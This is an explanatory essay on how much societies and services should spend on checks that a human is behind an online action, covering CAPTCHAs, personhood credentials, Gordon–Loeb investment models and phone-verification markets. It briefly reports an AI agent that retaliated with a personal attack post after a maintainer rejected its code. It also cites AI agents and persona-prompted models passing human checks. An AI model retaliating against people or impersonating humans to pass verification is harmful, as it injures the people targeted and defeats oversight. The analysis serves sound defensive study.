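# How much should societies spend to verify that an action came from a human?

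## What does it mean to verify that a human acted, and what does it cost?

Human verification is any check that aims to establish that a human, and not a program acting alone, is behind an action. Websites run such checks when someone opens an account, posts a review, buys a concert ticket or moves money. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, which at first asked users to read distorted letters and later to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot". CAPTCHAs worked tolerably well while most programs were clumsy, but many can now be passed by AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as using websites, from instructions in ordinary language. Services are therefore turning to checks based on phones, identity documents, face scans and digital credentials, which tend to be more expensive, slower or more intrusive.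 How much to spend on these checks depends first on what each one establishes, and people who argue about "proving you are human" often mean different things by it.

### One account, several checks

Take a woman, Ana, who opens an account with an online payment service because she wants to sell furniture. The service, or the people who deal with her, might want to know any of five things:

1. Presence: a human is at the keyboard now.
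2. Uniqueness: the account belongs to one person who does not already have another.
3. Named identity: that person is Ana, with her legal name and date of birth.
4. Authorisation: where a program acts, a person gave it permission to.
5. Authorship: a human wrote the words that the account posts.

Ana first meets a CAPTCHA and clicks on the pictures that contain bicycles. Her success is weak evidence of presence for those few seconds, because programs also solve these puzzles and fraudsters pay people to solve them. It is no evidence of uniqueness, because Ana could solve another one tomorrow for a second account.

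Next the service texts a code to her phone, and typing it back shows that she controls that number. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) treat this as weak evidence that the applicant has a physical device, since anyone can acquire virtual numbers online. Requiring a code makes a thousand accounts more expensive to open than one, but phone numbers are not scarce enough to show that two numbers belong to two different people.

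A payment service will usually want a name as well, so it asks Ana to photograph her driving licence and then her own face. If the licence is real and the face matches, the service has good evidence of named identity and of presence at that moment. It also gets uniqueness if it refuses a second account on the same document. But AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of almost anyone holding what looks like a licence, and Adler and colleagues note that criminals also buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Ana has also handed over far more information than the service needed if it only wanted to know whether a person was there.

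A personhood credential would answer that narrower question. It is a reusable digital proof that a trusted body, such as a government, issues once per person, and the holder can show it to many services without giving a name. As *Personhood credentials* defines it, the credential shows a service that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. Someone who enrols with three issuers can therefore hold three credentials. The credential also does not show that its holder is present. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes building such proofs on the European Union's digital identity wallet, and states that a site would learn that some person vouches for the browser, but not that this person is the one reading. Holders can also rent out their proofs, as happened with an earlier scheme called Idena.

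Now suppose Ana hands the account to an AI agent, which answers buyers and sends invoices. No human is present when it acts, and nothing fraudulent is going on. A buyer needs evidence of whose agent it is, what it is authorised to do, and whether Ana can withdraw that authorisation. Her sign-up checks provide none of this. Engineers have proposed protocols that let a person delegate limited powers to an agent and restrict them later, but these are newer than the other checks and serve a different purpose.

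In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, describes a case where authorisation was missing. An agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, an open-source charting library. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, turned it down, and the agent then published a post attacking him personally. Whoever had set it running stayed hidden and never had to answer for it. A better CAPTCHA would not have helped, since everybody could already see that Rathbun was a program. DiResta calls the general problem "attribution collapse", in which observers can no longer tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, working for one, or substituting its own judgment for a person's.

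Finally, Ana drafts her furniture listing with a chatbot, as many honest sellers do. The claim of authorship is then false, but every other claim can still be true. Adler and colleagues imagine the reverse case, which is worse: a large number of AI-run accounts that only repost things real people wrote. A detector of machine-written text would find nothing, because people wrote all of it, but the accounts would still create the false appearance of a crowd.

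### Errors, losses and defence costs

Any check can let a program through as a human (a false acceptance) or turn away a real person as a suspected program or impostor (a wrongful refusal). Making the same check stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases wrongful refusals. Neither error is rare. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study which found that bot-detection systems misfired on real traffic often enough to produce "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%.

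A single false acceptance may be only a nuisance, but a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many accounts to pose as separate people, is a larger danger. Reviews, petitions, public consultations and online votes are vulnerable because they count accounts as if they were people. Software makes a Sybil attack easier, but the attack does not require it, since one person with fifty accounts can honestly pass a presence check on each. Porcelli cites a result by the computer scientist John Douceur that such attacks are always possible in a system with no central authority to certify identities, which is why most serious proposals for proving uniqueness rely on some trusted issuer.

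Comparing a check with the harm it prevents requires calculating the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If one application in a hundred is a fake that gets in, and each of these costs £500, the expected loss is £5 per application.

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, provides a useful inventory of the harm. Written after a request from the UK Ministry of Defence, it gathers what researchers knew at the start of 2012 and sorts the costs into three kinds. Direct losses fall on victims and include stolen money and the hours they spend resetting their accounts. Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. For example, when customers stop trusting online banking, banks have to keep paying for branches and cheque clearing. Defence costs cover all prevention, from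 security software and fraud teams to the police, including the inconvenience it causes the public. The cost to society is the sum of all three.

One of their examples of a defence cost is an important message that a filter misfiles as spam. Wrongly refusing a real person is the same kind of error, so it also counts as a cost of the defence, as does the time users spend on puzzles and codes. Criminals' earnings are a separate figure and usually a much smaller one. A thief who strips the lead from a church roof may make a little cash and leave a repair bill in the tens of thousands, so a fraudster's takings are a poor guide to what stopping the fraud is worth.

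An invented example shows how much it can matter which costs are counted. Suppose Ana's payment service receives 100,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 are fake, and loses £500 on each fake it accepts. With no check, it loses £500,000 a year. A check that costs £1 per application and stops 80% of the fakes cuts those losses to £100,000. Counting only the company's own costs, the check is a good bargain, because the company spends £100,000 to save £400,000.

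The 99,000 real applicants each spend two minutes on the check, which comes to 3,300 hours, or £49,500 if an hour is worth £15. The check also wrongly refuses 3% of them. If each of those 2,970 people loses £40 in time and trouble, that adds £118,800. The full defence cost is then £268,300, more than two and a half times what the company paid. The check is still worth having, by about £130,000. Doubling the refusal rate would remove most of that margin without changing the company's security budget.

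The sum leaves out indirect losses, which would justify spending more on verification but which Anderson and colleagues regard as harder to assess than direct ones. It also puts no price on Ana's privacy, which would justify spending less.

### Automated traffic and the limits of human judgment

People who argue that the problem has become urgent usually cite the share of web traffic that comes from programs. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, put it at 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had not expected the share to pass half until the end of 2027. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts it at just over 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before.

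Those figures depend on what is counted and where. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, puts the automated share at only 35.5% for July to September 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. TechnologyChecker counts every request, and a person's browser requests images and scripts along with each page, while a crawler often requests only the page. That probably explains much of the gap between the two figures from Cloudflare's network. Imperva measures traffic to the sites it defends, where bots concentrate. The automated share also jumped about two points worldwide on 24 September, and rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. To TechnologyChecker, this looks more like a change in how Cloudflare classifies traffic than a change in behaviour. Still, both series have risen over the past year.

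Most of these programs are crawlers and scripts that don't pose as customers. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that, by Cloudflare's count, 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 collected material for training AI models. A single question to an AI assistant can also trigger about twenty searches, as Sandi Besen of IBM Research points out in IBM's *The web's top user?*, and each search counts as automated traffic even though a person asked the question.

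Thales, Imperva's parent company, classes 40% of internet traffic as "bad bots," according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. But a bad bot does not necessarily impersonate a human. By Imperva's figures, 27% of bot attacks in 2025 directly targeted APIs, the channels through which programs exchange data with a service, and bypassed the pages where a person would see a CAPTCHA.

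A much smaller figure bears more closely on human verification. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), which covers the company's own customers, found that AI agents and the browsers built around them made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. This agent traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year, from almost nothing. About 5% of it went to login pages and 2.3% to checkouts, where services have long assumed they are dealing with a person. HUMAN Security sells bot protection, so it has a reason to find this traffic alarming, but it also reports how small the shares are.

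A second reason for urgency seems stronger. The cheapest way to check that someone is human is for another person to notice when something is off, and that check has largely stopped working. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges exchanged text messages with a person and a program, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they could spot a bad imitation. The models did not pass reliably without the persona instruction, but a fraudster can supply one.

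People do somewhat better in larger, more casual settings. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot. Players who faced a bot identified it 60% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for uses such as banking. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would do better than chance, because they expected a smaller language and culture to help. The judges did not, getting 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong. Thirty-six games is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the other findings.

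Written text is no easier to judge. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) sums up earlier work in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a program had written short self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In the experiment behind *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers recognised truthful AI-written text as machine-made 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and AI-written falsehoods 58.6% of the time. The models in that experiment included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to spot. The one exception is people who use language models for writing every day. They identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away.

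Software can also recognise AI-written prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) shows that the strongest AI models do this about as well as specialised detectors, from a single sample, and can often name the company whose model produced the text. They do worse on text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, and a careful fraudster would probably use one of those. Sometimes they can also name the human who wrote a text, so a check on authorship may expose an anonymous writer. Such a check would also flag Ana's honest listing and pass the many accounts that repost other people's words.

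Services do not seem to buy protection according to what they have at risk. TechnologyChecker found bot-defence products, mostly Google's reCAPTCHA, on about 19% of the 29.9 million business sites it crawls, and its analyst concludes that firms install them like a utility. Financial firms run 1.87% of all the sites it could match to a company and 2.28% of those with bot defences. Retailers, whose sites attract the largest share of crawler requests, are slightly less likely than average to have any defence.

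## How should spending rise with the stakes?

Economists who study security usually start from the model in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which calculates how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The math isn't specific to information, and Gordon and Loeb note that it could apply to other assets. The model works quite well for checks on people who open accounts, until attackers start to respond.

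### The last dollar

The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds against a firm's existing protections. The potential loss, L, is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage a successful attack would cause. The firm's expected loss without extra spending is therefore vL. If the firm spends an extra sum, z, on protection, S(z,v) is the probability that an attack still succeeds.

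Gordon and Loeb assume little about S. It equals v when there is no extra spending. Each extra dollar lowers it, but by less than the dollar before, and no finite sum reduces it to zero.

Spending z reduces expected losses by [v − S(z,v)]L, so the net gain is [v − S(z,v)]L − z. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces expected losses by exactly one dollar. This happens when −S_z(z,v)L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which S changes as z rises.

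This is a stricter test than asking whether a check saves more than it costs overall. A firm that spends $100,000 and saves $400,000 has still spent too much if the last $20,000 of spending saved only $5,000.

Calculating a number from the model requires a formula for S. One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb consider is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.0001, the first $10,000 halves the probability of a successful attack, the next $20,000 halves it again, and the next $40,000 halves it a third time.

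With this formula, the next dollar saves αvL/(αz + 1)² of expected loss. Setting that equal to 1 gives (αz + 1)² = αvL, and so:

best z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

If αvL is less than 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the firm should spend nothing.

### A hundred times the stakes

These figures are illustrations computed from the model with α = 0.0001, not measurements of any real service. When the expected loss is below $10,000, the best spending is zero. At an expected loss of $100,000, the best spending is about $21,600, which cuts the expected loss to about $31,600. At $10 million, the best spending is about $306,000, so a hundredfold rise in the stakes raises the best spending only about fourteenfold.

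Spending rises and then falls as a share of the expected loss. It peaks at 25% when the expected loss is $40,000 and drops to about 3% at $10 million. In the $10 million case, the firm still expects to lose about $316,000 a year despite its defences, but spending more would cost it more than it saved.

The fourteenfold rise depends on the formula. If each extra dollar instead removes 0.01% of the remaining risk, the best spending rises only threefold, from about $23,000 for the smaller loss to $69,000 for the larger one. Under both formulas, the best spending eventually rises much more slowly than the stakes.

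The payment service that Ana joined shows how a firm might estimate α. Without a check it lost £500,000 a year, and a check costing £100,000 stopped 80% of the fakes. If the formula holds, α is 0.00004 and the best spending is about £86,800. Cutting spending to that amount would save the service only about £1,400 a year, so it was already spending close to the best amount.

That budget was nearly perfect only for the company, because z in the model counts only the firm's own money. Applicants in the example bore a further £168,300 in lost time and wrongful refusals, or about £1.68 for each pound the company spent. If those costs rise and fall with the company's spending, the last pound has to save £2.68 to be worth spending, and the best budget falls to about £43,000. The total cost to the company and its applicants then falls from £368,300 to about £299,200. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity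 Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) describes a later model by Farrow and Szanton that also counts inconvenience as a cost.

Stakes can also rise because a firm is easier to attack. In the formula above, spending depends only on the product vL, so it makes no difference whether more fakes get in or each one does more damage. In Gordon and Loeb's second formula, S = v^(αz+1), the effects of v and L differ. When α is 0.00001 and L is $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the protection is already good, and above it each dollar reduces the risk too little.

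That result is awkward for human verification. An open sign-up form lets in every fake, so its vulnerability is 1, and under the second formula no amount of spending would help. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, argues that the formula in its plain form therefore cannot describe any real threat. Sign-up forms support this argument, because adding even a crude puzzle keeps some programs out.

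### When AI weakens the check

The usual worry about AI agents is that they make existing checks less effective. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026), which proposes repeated tests of human effort, says the security margin of CAPTCHAs is eroding as AI systems get better at perception and reasoning. In the model, a weaker check has a smaller α because each dollar buys less protection.

| α | Cost of the first halving of risk | Best spending, expected loss $100,000 | Expected loss that remains | Best spending, expected loss $10 million |
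|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $10,000 | $21,600 | $31,600 | $306,000 |
| 0.00004 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $475,000 |
| 0.000015 | $66,700 | $15,000 | $81,600 | $750,000 |
| 0.00001 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $900,000 |

With $100,000 at stake, spending rises a little as the check weakens, then falls sharply. A weaker check means the firm must spend more to reach any given level of safety, but it also makes safety less worth buying. The second effect is larger once αvL falls below 4.

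The benefit of having the check shrinks well before spending on it does. At α = 0.0001, the check leaves the firm about $46,800 better off than having none. At α = 0.000015, the firm still spends $15,000, but the benefit is about $3,400, so the firm can't judge the check's value by the size of its budget.

With $10 million at stake, the same tenfold weakening nearly triples the best spending, which would keep rising until α fell to 0.0000004. Whether better AI should make services spend more on human verification therefore depends on the stakes. A bank probably should spend more, while a small forum may do better to drop the check and deal with spam some other way.

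The table holds the expected loss L fixed, but AI may raise it by making fake applications cheaper to produce, so that more people attempt them. Suppose α falls from 0.0001 to 0.00004 while the extra attempts raise L from $100,000 to $250,000. The best spending is then about $54,000, compared with $25,000 if L had stayed at $100,000.

The original model covers a single period, but checks go out of date. Krutilla and colleagues extend it by treating protection as a stock of software, equipment and trained staff that loses value each year at a rate δ, while the money tied up in it could have earned a return r. With the same formula for S, the best stock is (√(αvL/(r + δ)) − 1)/α. If r is 5% and the stock loses 30% of its value a year, an expected loss of $100,000 at α = 0.0001 justifies a stock worth about $43,400, with about $13,000 a year to maintain it. If AI raises the loss of value to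 90% a year, the best stock shrinks to about $22,400 but upkeep rises to about $20,200, so the firm spends about half as much again each year for weaker protection.

Spending on a durable check also becomes worthwhile at a lower expected loss. In the 30% case, the threshold is $3,500 instead of $10,000. This is one reason to prefer a credential tied to a physical enrolment over a puzzle that next year's models will solve, if the enrolment doesn't cost too much.

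### Where the 37% comes from

Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, under both of their formulas, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007), the university's Robert H. Smith School of Business presented this as a general finding that spending more than 37% is uneconomical. In an interview with Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of the same school, Gordon recalls that the US Better Business Bureau recommended the model to small businesses.

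Marc Lelarge's proof in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) gives the clearest account of why the ceiling exists. It assumes that no dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, which makes the remaining risk a log-convex function of spending. This is a stronger condition than Gordon and Loeb's, which only requires each dollar to remove a smaller amount of risk than the last.

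At the best level of spending, z, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. If the remaining expected loss is R, that dollar removed a fraction 1/R of it. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction of the loss remaining at the time, so the original expected loss must have been at least R·e^(z/R). Spending as a share of the original loss is therefore at most (z/R)·e^(−z/R). This bound is highest, at 1/e, when z equals R, meaning the firm spends as much on protection as it still expects to lose.

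How close a firm's spending can get to the ceiling depends on the formula. In the general version of Gordon and Loeb's first formula, v/(αz + 1)^β, a larger β means that spending reduces risk faster. The maximum share is 25% for β = 1, about 30% for β = 2 and about 35% for β = 10. As β grows, it approaches the 37% ceiling but never reaches it. In the second formula, each dollar removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk, so the share can reach the ceiling.

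Lelarge also explains why real defences might be log-convex. Suppose a firm can choose from several protections, each of which lets through some fraction of attacks. If they work independently, the fractions multiply. A sensible firm first buys the protections that cut the most risk per dollar, so each further dollar brings a smaller proportional gain. He also has to assume that the firm can buy part of a protection, which smooths out the jumps between them.

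The assumption that checks fail independently looks doubtful for human verification. Suppose a phone code and a document check each stop 80% of fakes. If they fail independently, 4% get through both. If the same fraudsters can beat both, because they already have AI tools, rented numbers and stolen passport photographs, 20% get through and the money spent on the second check is wasted. The real figure is presumably between the two, and probably moves closer to 20% as one capable agent learns to handle more kinds of check.

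### How the ceiling breaks

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% held for every formula that met their conditions. In 2006, the Estonian researcher Jan Willemson answered that it does not, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. He considers threats that enough money can remove completely, using the formula S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete safety and k describes how quickly the returns diminish.

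If the expected loss is $100,000, complete safety costs $100,000, and k is very close to 2, the best spending is about $50,000. This is 50% of the original expected loss, well above the ceiling, and it reduces the expected loss to about $25,000. Willemson shows that a small change to the tail of the curve, so that the risk never quite reaches zero, makes examples like this meet the original conditions.

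He then drops a technical requirement, that the curve's second derivative be continuous, and lets k approach 1. The curve becomes nearly straight, and the best level of spending can approach 100% of the expected loss. If every dollar spent saves $1.05 until the risk is gone, the firm gains by spending until then. But a firm that spends $95,000 to remove a $100,000 loss is only $5,000 better off, so the decision matters least in the cases that exceed the ceiling by the most.

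Kjell Hausken, an economist at the University of Stavanger, questioned the assumption of diminishing returns. Krutilla and colleagues review work in which he tried curves of several shapes, including straight lines and curves where early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot. With such curves, the best budget can exceed 37% and can jump suddenly as vulnerability rises. In a later paper, *Returns to information security investment* (2014), Hausken distinguishes environments where modest spending deters most attackers from those where only substantial spending does.

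In human verification, the first dollars sometimes help a lot and sometimes help little. A simple puzzle deters many clumsy scripts at almost no cost. It won't stop a modern AI agent, and nothing may until the service asks for something the agent can't supply. As attackers shift from scripts to agents, more of the protection comes from later spending, so the 37% ceiling becomes less reliable just when services most need guidance.

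### Attackers who try again

Gordon and Loeb state that they do not model attackers who adapt to new defences. Ebel and Mitra (2023) do, in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*. In their model, the defender first chooses how much to spend. The attacker then sees how vulnerable the system is and decides how many times to try, paying a fixed cost for each attempt and collecting a prize if any succeeds.

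In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a defender could lose $100,000 and an attacker could gain $70,000, with each attempt costing the attacker $3,500. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the defender spends nothing extra, their formulas imply that the attacker makes about four attempts and gets in about 93% of the time. Under the Gordon–Loeb model, the defender should spend about $12,500, which cuts the chance of success per attempt to about 20%. But the attacker responds by trying about seven times and still gets in 78% of the time. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the best policy is to spend about $73,000, nearly six times as much, which makes attacking unprofitable, so the attacker stays away.

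Most of that gap comes from counting repeated attempts. If a check has a false acceptance rate of 20%, someone who can retry with a new browser, phone number and face will soon get through. A limit on retries is therefore one of the best investments a service can make, if it can recognise the same applicant coming back.

Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best option is to spend enough to deter the attacker entirely, to spend something less, or to spend nothing. In the illustration above, the best spending rises with vulnerability to about $95,000 when v is about 0.65, then drops to zero because deterrence would cost more than the loss. For the most vulnerable systems, some moderate spending becomes worthwhile again. They also find that, at first, an attacker makes more attempts as the defender spends more, because getting in takes more tries.

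Their attacker knows the defender's weaknesses, acts rationally and has only one target. Real fraudsters know less and can choose other targets. In *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, Hausken (2006) lets attackers divide their effort between firms, so part of what one firm gains from a stricter check may come from attacks moving to other firms. He also finds that a firm's best spending rises with the threat, then falls to zero when the threat is overwhelming, unless the law requires it to spend.

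An attacker may also need to pass a check only once. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), which designs a test for telling genuine AI agents from simple scripts, notes that a client could use a model to pass the challenge and then switch to scripts. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026), which proposes repeated tests of human effort, raises the same problem for checks on people, since a single test at sign-up does little against someone who keeps many accounts going for months. Checking more often raises costs for attackers but also for everyone else, and Ana's fellow applicants would bear the £1.68 per pound again at each check.

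### Probabilities nobody knows

All this assumes that a firm can estimate v, L and α. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities, and that large losses are especially hard to value. They exclude catastrophic losses because a firm facing ruin would not judge risks by their expected loss. The model therefore does not cover a service that protects elections or a national payment system.

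Evidence on the shape of S is thinner still. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model*, Willemson examines the only empirical test he knows of, in which Tanaka and Matsuura used data on email viruses. Gordon and Loeb's second formula fitted better than their first, but Willemson notes that some third formula might have fitted better than either. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) still cites a shortage of public data on losses as a reason for assuming that the size of a loss is unrelated to the number of attacks under way.

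Rough estimates may still be good enough. With $100,000 at stake and α = 0.0001, the best spending is $21,600, and the total cost, including remaining losses, is about $53,200. Spending $10,000 or $40,000, roughly half or twice the best amount, raises the total to $60,000. That is only 13% more, because total cost changes little near its minimum. Rough estimates are no longer good enough when a check either works or does not, or when the attacker can be deterred only above a certain level of spending.

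*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a practical way to apply the model without a formula for S. A firm sorts what it protects by value and vulnerability, then asks whether each extra million dollars will save more than a million. In the paper's example of an invented household appliance maker, a data set worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million. A data set of the same value with an 80% chance gets only $3 million, because the example assumes that spending reduces risk fastest where protection is worst. For human verification, managers could ask the same question of each check they are considering, and test the check on a sample of traffic before buying it.

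Uncertainty can be a reason to wait. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reviews research that treats a security purchase as an option: the less a firm knows, the more it gains by waiting, and firms that share information invest sooner. A service choosing an identity system while AI is changing quickly has a good reason to avoid a five-year contract, but less reason to leave its sign-up page unprotected in the meantime. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) varied how uncertain the costs were and found that the best package of controls changed, but some controls stayed in every solution. A firm can buy those first while it waits to decide on the others.

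Callegaro and colleagues instead let spending respond to attacks. In their model, each attack makes another more likely for a while, as when a working trick spreads among fraudsters. With the settings from one of their simulations, a background rate of 27 attacks per period leads to a long-run average of 67.5. In their tests, a budget that rose during bursts did considerably better than a fixed one. For human verification, this supports checks that a service can tighten for a week and then relax, which also spares ordinary users the stricter checks the rest of the time.

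### Checks that come in lumps

Gordon and Loeb's main result assumes that even a very small payment buys some protection and that the firm has no set-up costs. They acknowledge that fixed costs would change the answer. Suppose a firm with $100,000 at stake and α = 0.0001 must first pay $30,000 to connect to an identity provider. If it goes ahead, it spends about $51,600 in total, over half of the expected loss. The $30,000 set-up cost also raises the stakes at which any spending becomes worthwhile from $10,000 to about $74,600. If the set-up instead costs $50,000, the firm should spend nothing.

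In most decisions about human verification, a service picks from a few methods, so its spending rises in steps. Imagine that a puzzle costs $2,000 a year and stops 30% of fakes, a phone code costs $15,000 and stops 70%, and a document and face check costs $60,000 and stops 95%. The service wants to minimize the cost of the check plus the losses from fakes that get through. Now suppose AI improves, so that the puzzle stops no fakes, the phone code stops 40%, and the document and face check stops 90%.

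| Expected loss with no check | Best choice before | Best choice after |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Puzzle, $2,000 | Nothing |
| $100,000 | Phone code, $15,000 | Document check, $60,000 |
| $10 million | Document check, $60,000 | Document check, $60,000 |

These prices are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Under the smooth formula, spending with $100,000 at stake rose slightly and then fell to zero. Here it quadruples, because the service can switch to a stronger check as the cheap one fails. Services with little to lose stop checking, and those with moderate stakes start asking for passports. The service with $10 million at stake has no better check to buy, so its budget stays the same while its remaining losses rise from $500,000 to $1 million a year. It would pay up to $500,000 a year, on top of the $60,000 it already spends, for a check that restored the old level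 of protection.

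## What does it cost an attacker to pass as human?

A check stops a profit-seeking attacker only if faking a human costs more than one fake can earn. A service can therefore protect itself by raising the attacker's costs, usually with a stricter check, or by lowering what a fake can earn. A shop that gives every new customer a $5 voucher could ask for a passport, or it could make the voucher valid only on orders over $50.

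The rule does not cover attackers who are not after money, such as a government trying to sway a foreign election, because they have no break-even point. A higher price still limits how many fakes they can buy.

To apply the rule, a service has to know how much it costs to beat its check. Porobov (2026) points out in *The Price of Forgery* that companies work this out by trial and error and keep the answer private. He defines the price of forgery as the dollar amount an attacker needs to forge an identity that a given check would accept.

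### Why large attacks are cheaper

Porobov's formula is:

price of forgery = c + (F + R)/n

Here c is the cost of each additional fake, including labour and fees, F is the attacker's set-up cost, and n is the number of fakes the attacker can make money from. R is the total profit, which the formula includes because attackers want to do more than break even.

Suppose a bot farmer pays 10 cents per fake and $500 for software, and won't attack for less than $1,000 in profit. With 1,000 fakes, the price of forgery, meaning what each fake must earn to make the attack worthwhile, is $0.10 + $1,500/1,000, or $1.60. With 100,000 fakes, it is 11.5 cents, about a fourteenth as much, even though the check is the same. A service can therefore raise the price of forgery without changing the check by limiting how many fakes one attacker can profit from.

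### Paying people to expose their own fakes

Porobov proposes measuring the price of a fake identity by auction, with a protocol called Upala. A service puts money into a pool and offers a small sum to everyone who has passed its check. They can claim it at any time, but only by giving up the identity for good. The offer starts low and rises in steps, perhaps once a day. Honest users have little reason to give up an account for a few cents, but a bot farmer will start claiming as soon as the offer exceeds the cost of a fake. When there are enough claims to suggest a coordinated attack, the service records the offer as the price of forgery, lowers it and starts again.

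The pool also grows during each step, for example from $1,000 to $5,000, because a small pool may not be worth attacking. If the pool holds M dollars, Porobov's formula implies that a farmer breaks even at an offer of c/(1 − F/M). The farmer who pays 10 cents per fake (c) and $500 for software (F) breaks even at 20 cents if the pool is $1,000, and at about 11 cents if it is $5,000. No offer would attract this farmer to a pool of $500 or less, so a service that put up too little money could wrongly conclude that its check was unbeatable.

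Porobov answers the usual objection that paying bots is absurd by arguing that the money buys information about the price of forgery, and that the service can never lose more than the pool. A service that doesn't know this price may overspend on protecting accounts that are worth little, or find out only after an attack that it spent too little. Knowing the price can sometimes let it stop spending altogether, because an account worth less than the price of forgery needs no further defence.

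Critics also worry that the payments encourage forgery. Porobov compares the payments to bug bounties, which software companies pay to people who report security holes. Each claim gives the service information it can use to design a harder check. But a farmer who expects this may keep a trick secret. If a cheap trick also works on twenty other sites, revealing it for 15 cents a fake isn't worthwhile, and the auction will overstate the price. Competition reduces the problem, since a rival may empty the pool while the farmer waits.

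Siddarth and colleagues raised two more objections in a 2020 review of systems for proving personhood. They feared that scores in dollars would favour the rich. Porobov answers that every check already has a price, which attackers know and defenders do not, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. That seems right for a single service, though attackers could also use a public list of prices to choose where to start. The reviewers also feared a rush to claim from the pools, like a run on a bank. Porobov's reply to this objection is stronger, because each pool is separate and anyone who joins the rush loses an identity.

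The auction also counts real people who sell their accounts, as when operators on Idena paid roughly $20 a month for each validated account. Porobov regards counting these sales as a strength, because a bought account harms a service that allows one vote per person as much as a forged one does.

### The market in phone codes

Porobov gives a method but no measurements, but one part of a fake identity has a market price. Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The vendors use SIM farms, which are banks of thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in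 *Science* in December 2025, presents the researchers' analysis of data from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

The team found seventeen vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The university says the index uses prices from four of these at a time, while the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* gives five. The average gives more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock. These are asking prices, so they do not show how many codes people bought.

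The differences between countries are enormous. Take an attacker who wants 1,000 fake accounts and expects each to earn $1:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Cost of 1,000 fakes | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | −$3,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | −$2,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | $740 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | $900 |
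| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | $920 |

The attack is profitable in the UK but not in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. To deter this attacker, a service that accepts UK numbers would have to make verification ten times as expensive or reduce what each fake account earns to less than 10 cents.

Japan's high price protects a service only if the service requires a Japanese number. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, notes that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. Requiring local numbers would block such accounts, but it would also turn away honest foreigners.

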